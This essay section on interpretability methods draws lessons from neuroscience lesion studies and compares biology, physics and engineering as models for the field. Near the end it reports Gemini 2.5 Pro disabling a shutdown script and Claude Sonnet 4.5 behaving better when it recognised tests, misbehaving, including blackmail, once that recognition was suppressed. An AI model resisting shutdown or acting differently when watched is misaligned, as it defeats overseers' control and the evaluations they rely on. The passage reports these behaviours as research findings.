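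Nobody has a formal definition of honest or harmless text. A second network could score the first network's outputs for honesty or harmlessness, and a proof might then show that the scores stay high. But the proof would only cover the scores, and the first network might produce harmful text that the second one scores as safe.

A specification could instead refer to the model's internals. For example, a verifier might prove that a model's decision about a loan stays the same however much we change its activations along a direction that represents the applicant's sex. But the verifier can't check that the direction represents sex, or that the model doesn't also encode sex somewhere else. Evidence for those claims has to come from the kind of research that helps people understand the model.

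## Lessons from neuroscience, and biology, physics and engineering as models for the field

To study systems they did not design, neuroscientists and other biologists remove parts, record activity and trace connections, much as interpretability researchers do. Two well-known critiques examine how much these methods would reveal about a machine that engineers already understand.

### Could a biologist fix a radio?

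In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair an old radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that it should play music. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove parts one at a time. One laboratory finds that the music stops without a long extendable metal object, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a graphite object, which it names the Really Important Component, and shows that some radios play without the metal one. The two groups argue until someone finds a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

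Every experiment in this story gives a correct result. An engineer would probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands, but removing parts doesn't reveal that a radio has to pick up a signal. The biologists could replace a visibly burnt-out part, but they could not repair a radio whose adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections would show the fault.

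Lazebnik blamed the lack of a formal, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the value of every part and lets an engineer spot familiar groups such as an amplifier, whereas a biologist's diagram mostly shows arrows between proteins. Neural networks suggest that this diagnosis is incomplete, because their parameters are already an exact, quantitative description that nobody can read. Engineers also have a stock of modules whose purpose they know. Interpretability researchers are still collecting theirs, and induction heads are one of the few clear examples.

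### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the question on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

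To imitate brain lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 transistors in the third row are specific to a single game, because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose a transistor passes the carry from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth. If only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry while starting up, damaging the transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The transistor's function is still to pass the carry, which a fourth game might also need.

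Other standard analyses did little better. Neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows how a cell's firing depends on a stimulus. A few transistors had switching rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but during *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

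The most successful analysis summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock signal, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals explain little of how the chip works. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders built from logic gates, which are in turn built from transistors. None of the analyses led to this description, even with a perfect wiring diagram and a complete record of activity. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas describes an "incredibly vast" gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps to compute.

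One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), a news article about the study, quotes the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux, who notes that the 6502 works through its instructions one at a time, whereas a brain does many things at once. Jonas and Kording agree that generalising requires care, but reply that the chip should be easier to analyse because it is small, has no random noise and contains only one type of transistor. That reply is not fully convincing, because a method designed for many cells sharing a job could fail on a simple machine that works differently. Transformers are somewhere in between, since they do many calculations in parallel within each layer but run the layers in a fixed order.

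A more damaging objection is that starting a video game is far too complicated a behaviour for this kind of experiment. Jonas and Kording largely concede this. They say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that chips contain adders. Interpretability researchers can meet both conditions, as they did with the sentences about Mary and John, which isolate one small task for which they had a simple algorithm in mind. So the study is strong evidence against exploring a system with standard tools and no hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against using lesions to test a hypothesis.

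Jonas and Kording also recommend trying out methods on systems whose workings are known. The Tracr compiler now makes this possible for transformers.

### Silencing a brain region and destroying it

Disabling a brain region can mislead researchers about what it does, even when the behaviour is simple and the experiment is careful. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a brain region in zebra finches that sends signals to HVC, the region thought to generate the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the songs broke down into something like the babbling of a young bird. When they permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the songs were normal two days later, when the birds first sang again. The birds had not practised in between, so they can't have relearned the song. The breakdown under the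 drug therefore doesn't show that Nif helps to generate the song.

Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC in four birds and destroyed most of Nif on one side of the brain. HVC activity dropped sharply, then recovered over several hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. They concluded that HVC normally relies on excitation from Nif but can become more sensitive when it loses that excitation.

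A single neuron shows how this could work. Let

output = max(0, s + n − θ)

where s is the signal for a note (1 or 0), n is a steady input from Nif, and θ is the neuron's threshold.

| | n | θ | Output when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nif just silenced | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the threshold adjusts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input from Nif, n, is always 1, so it carries no information about the song, yet removing it stops the note. In an artificial network, replacing n with its average instead of zero would avoid the error.

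Permanent lesions can mislead too. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two structures in primate brains that can each trigger eye movements. Destroying either one causes only temporary problems, but destroying both causes lasting ones. We would expect this pattern from an OR gate, so an animal's recovery from a lesion doesn't prove that the lost part did nothing.

A behaviour sometimes returns without a full return of the neural activity behind it. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment on songbirds that permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of others, in the song circuit. The song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original. Yet single neurons in HVC, part of that circuit, still fired less than before, and one type of rhythmic activity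 remained unusually strong. Biologists use the word degeneracy for cases in which different internal arrangements produce the same behaviour, as the two XOR networks do. The songbird case is less clear-cut because the lower firing rate comes from recordings made with the lights off, so the birds may or may not produce the recovered song in a new way.

### When every activation is available

*Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) predicted that better tools would shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. Research on artificial neural networks has faced that second bottleneck from the start, since every activation is available. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that even a full map of a brain's connections would leave out how each neuron responds, which depends on that neuron's mix of ion channels.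 In an artificial network, researchers know the formula for every neuron.

Potts notes that biologists don't seem daunted by their task, and argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. These properties are a good reason to expect faster progress, but the simulated microprocessor had them too, and complete access to it was not enough to understand it.

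Because researchers have full access to a neural network, they can't blame a wrong answer on noise, missing data or surgical damage. They still have to decide which units to study, which inputs to compare and what to infer about a component's function from its effect. They can also run so many experiments that some results will look meaningful by chance.

### Two proposals drawn from neuroscience

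In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) draw a warning for interpretability research from projects to map all the brain's connections. Supporters expected that enough low-level detail would reveal how the brain produces thought, but critics say the projects "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one mental ability. Another is that nobody can search such a large system without assumptions, and unstated assumptions are hard to test.

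Vilas and colleagues propose describing a mechanism at four levels. They keep Marr's three and add a level of primitives, the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. Their example is how a language model recalls facts:

- Problem: given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", return the missing item, Paris.
- Algorithm: raise the scores of items associated with the subject and of items associated with the relation, add the scores and choose the highest.
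- Primitive: a key-value memory, which detects a pattern in the input (the key) and promotes associated items (the value).
- Implementation: the layers of neurons or attention heads that act as this memory.

With made-up scores, a simplified version of the algorithm works like this:

| | Paris | French | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with France | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Associated with "capital" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
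| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Neither set of associations has to contain the whole fact, so finding the layer that responds to "France" does not show that the whole fact is stored there or that editing that layer would change it. Vilas and colleagues cite research in which locating the layers that carry a fact did not reveal how to edit it successfully. They suspect the explanation left out the steps between the layers and the answer.

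They also call for severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong hypothesis would probably fail. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right, and a method confirms right hypotheses 90% of the time. If it also confirms wrong ones 80% of the time, a positive result raises the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If it confirms wrong ones 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. The test using non-linear alignment maps, which scored 100% on untrained language models, is an extreme example of one that isn't severe.

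The second proposal concentrates on what a researcher may infer from each kind of result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list six principles, which amount to these questions:

- Measurement: would a different way of measuring give a different picture?
- Units: is the behaviour organised in neurons, directions, circuits or something else?
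- Use: does the network use the information that researchers can decode?
- Role: what does a component do, beyond affecting the output?
- Organisation: how do the components depend on one another?
- Invariance: what stays the same across conditions, training runs and models?

After answering the last question, researchers may need to revisit the second. For example, if two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model find different features that span the same space, the space may be a better unit than the features.

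An experiment on mice shows how learning what the parts of a system do can help reveal how they are organised. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a region in each half of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

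Hu and colleagues compare the finches' recovery to self-repair in language models, where later components make up for an ablated one. In both cases, the effect of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds. Silencing Nif made it look more important to the song than it was, whereas self-repair makes an ablated component look less important than it is. A trained network also can't recover over two days as the finches did, because its parameters stay fixed. Researchers could remove a component and then train the network further, but that training would be a form of practice, and the finches recovered without any.

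Both proposals are sensible and rest on argument and examples. Neither group tested whether researchers who follow its advice reach better explanations. The six questions also lack a standard for how much evidence is enough to answer each one.

### Biology, physics and engineering

Researchers who agree on all these rules of inference can still disagree about what the field should try to produce. They often compare their field to biology, physics or engineering.

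| | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | An accurate, detailed account of how a particular model works | Tracing how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin |
| Physics | A few quantitative laws that hold for many models | Predicting a good training setting for a large model from a small one |
| Engineering | A method that beats the alternatives on a practical task | Stopping a model from behaving better because it recognises a test |

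The comparison with biology fits because training, like evolution, produces structures that nobody planned. Leo Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, argues in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that understanding mechanisms is most valuable when competing hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart. Detailed study of mechanisms has also had practical benefits that researchers didn't need to specify in advance. According to Potts, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state-space models, an alternative to transformers, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved image models.

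The main objection is that researchers can accumulate details without understanding the system. Lazebnik complained that the role of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, seemed to become more mysterious as the number of papers on it passed 23,000. A study of a language model also goes out of date much faster than a study of a protein, so it is worth more if some of the model's mechanisms recur in later models. Researchers can find out whether they recur only by examining those later models.

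Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for physics as a model for the field. They expect a "learning mechanics" that predicts the broad statistics of training, internal representations and performance from first principles. As evidence that it is emerging, they cite simplified networks with exact solutions, useful approximations for very large networks, simple empirical laws, a growing theory of training settings, and behaviour common to many kinds of network.

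One of their examples is easy to derive. In each training step, a network's parameters change by −ηg, where g is the average gradient over a batch of examples and η is the learning rate. Two steps on separate batches of equal size change the parameters by −η(g₁ + g₂). Now combine the batches into one and double the learning rate. A single step changes the parameters by

−2η × (g₁ + g₂)/2 = −η(g₁ + g₂)

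Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, and taking half as many steps, should leave training almost unchanged as long as the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next. A related theory lets developers choose a learning rate on a small model and use it for a much larger one. The best argument for looking for such laws is that they apply even to networks whose internals nobody has examined.

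The same generality is a weakness for anyone worried about a particular model, because the batch-size rule holds whether the network is learning to translate or to deceive. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. Much of the theory is also missing. For instance, nobody can reliably predict from first principles how fast a model's error will fall as the model grows. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they hope to explain why training produces the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find. In Salmon's terms, that explanation would be etiological, so it could not replace a constitutive one.

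The case for engineering as a model comes from a Google DeepMind interpretability team that used to pursue full reverse engineering. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had changed course, partly because it was disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work. The team now starts from a practical goal, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how well they reconstructed activations, but later found that this measure was a poor guide to their usefulness. Testing them on tasks was more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

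Simple methods can be surprisingly effective. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, researchers found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations. The model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt said clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

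Google DeepMind's main example, which comes from Anthropic, shows the appeal and limits of this approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

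But the intervention may have caused some of the misbehaviour, so 8% may not be the rate at which the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test. This is the same problem as with the silenced finches. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, and reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. A higher rate of misbehaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the intervention worked as intended. Researchers also need to know what else the direction affects, which is a question about mechanism.

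*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that performance measures displace understanding. Interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so only research that scores well survives. Google DeepMind replies that a task can itself test understanding, as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and asks another group to discover it. It also warns that people can optimise too narrowly for a task. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could pass a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

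The three approaches conflict on how to use toy models, such as the network that adds modulo 113. Simon and colleagues put simple, solvable cases first, as physicists did with the hydrogen atom. A biologist might study the network as a model organism, like the zebra finch, and check whether other networks work the same way. Google DeepMind leaves toy models, and even GPT-2 small, off its list of settings likely to be useful, because their quirks may not generalise. It doesn't rule out such projects, but expects them to have a more convincing link to a practical goal.

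Research on addition gives some support to both sides. The circles that represent numbers in the small network later turned up in much larger language models, so they were not peculiar to that network. But someone who had studied only the small network would still have had to study a language model directly to find out how it combines two numbers, even though they would have known to look for circles.
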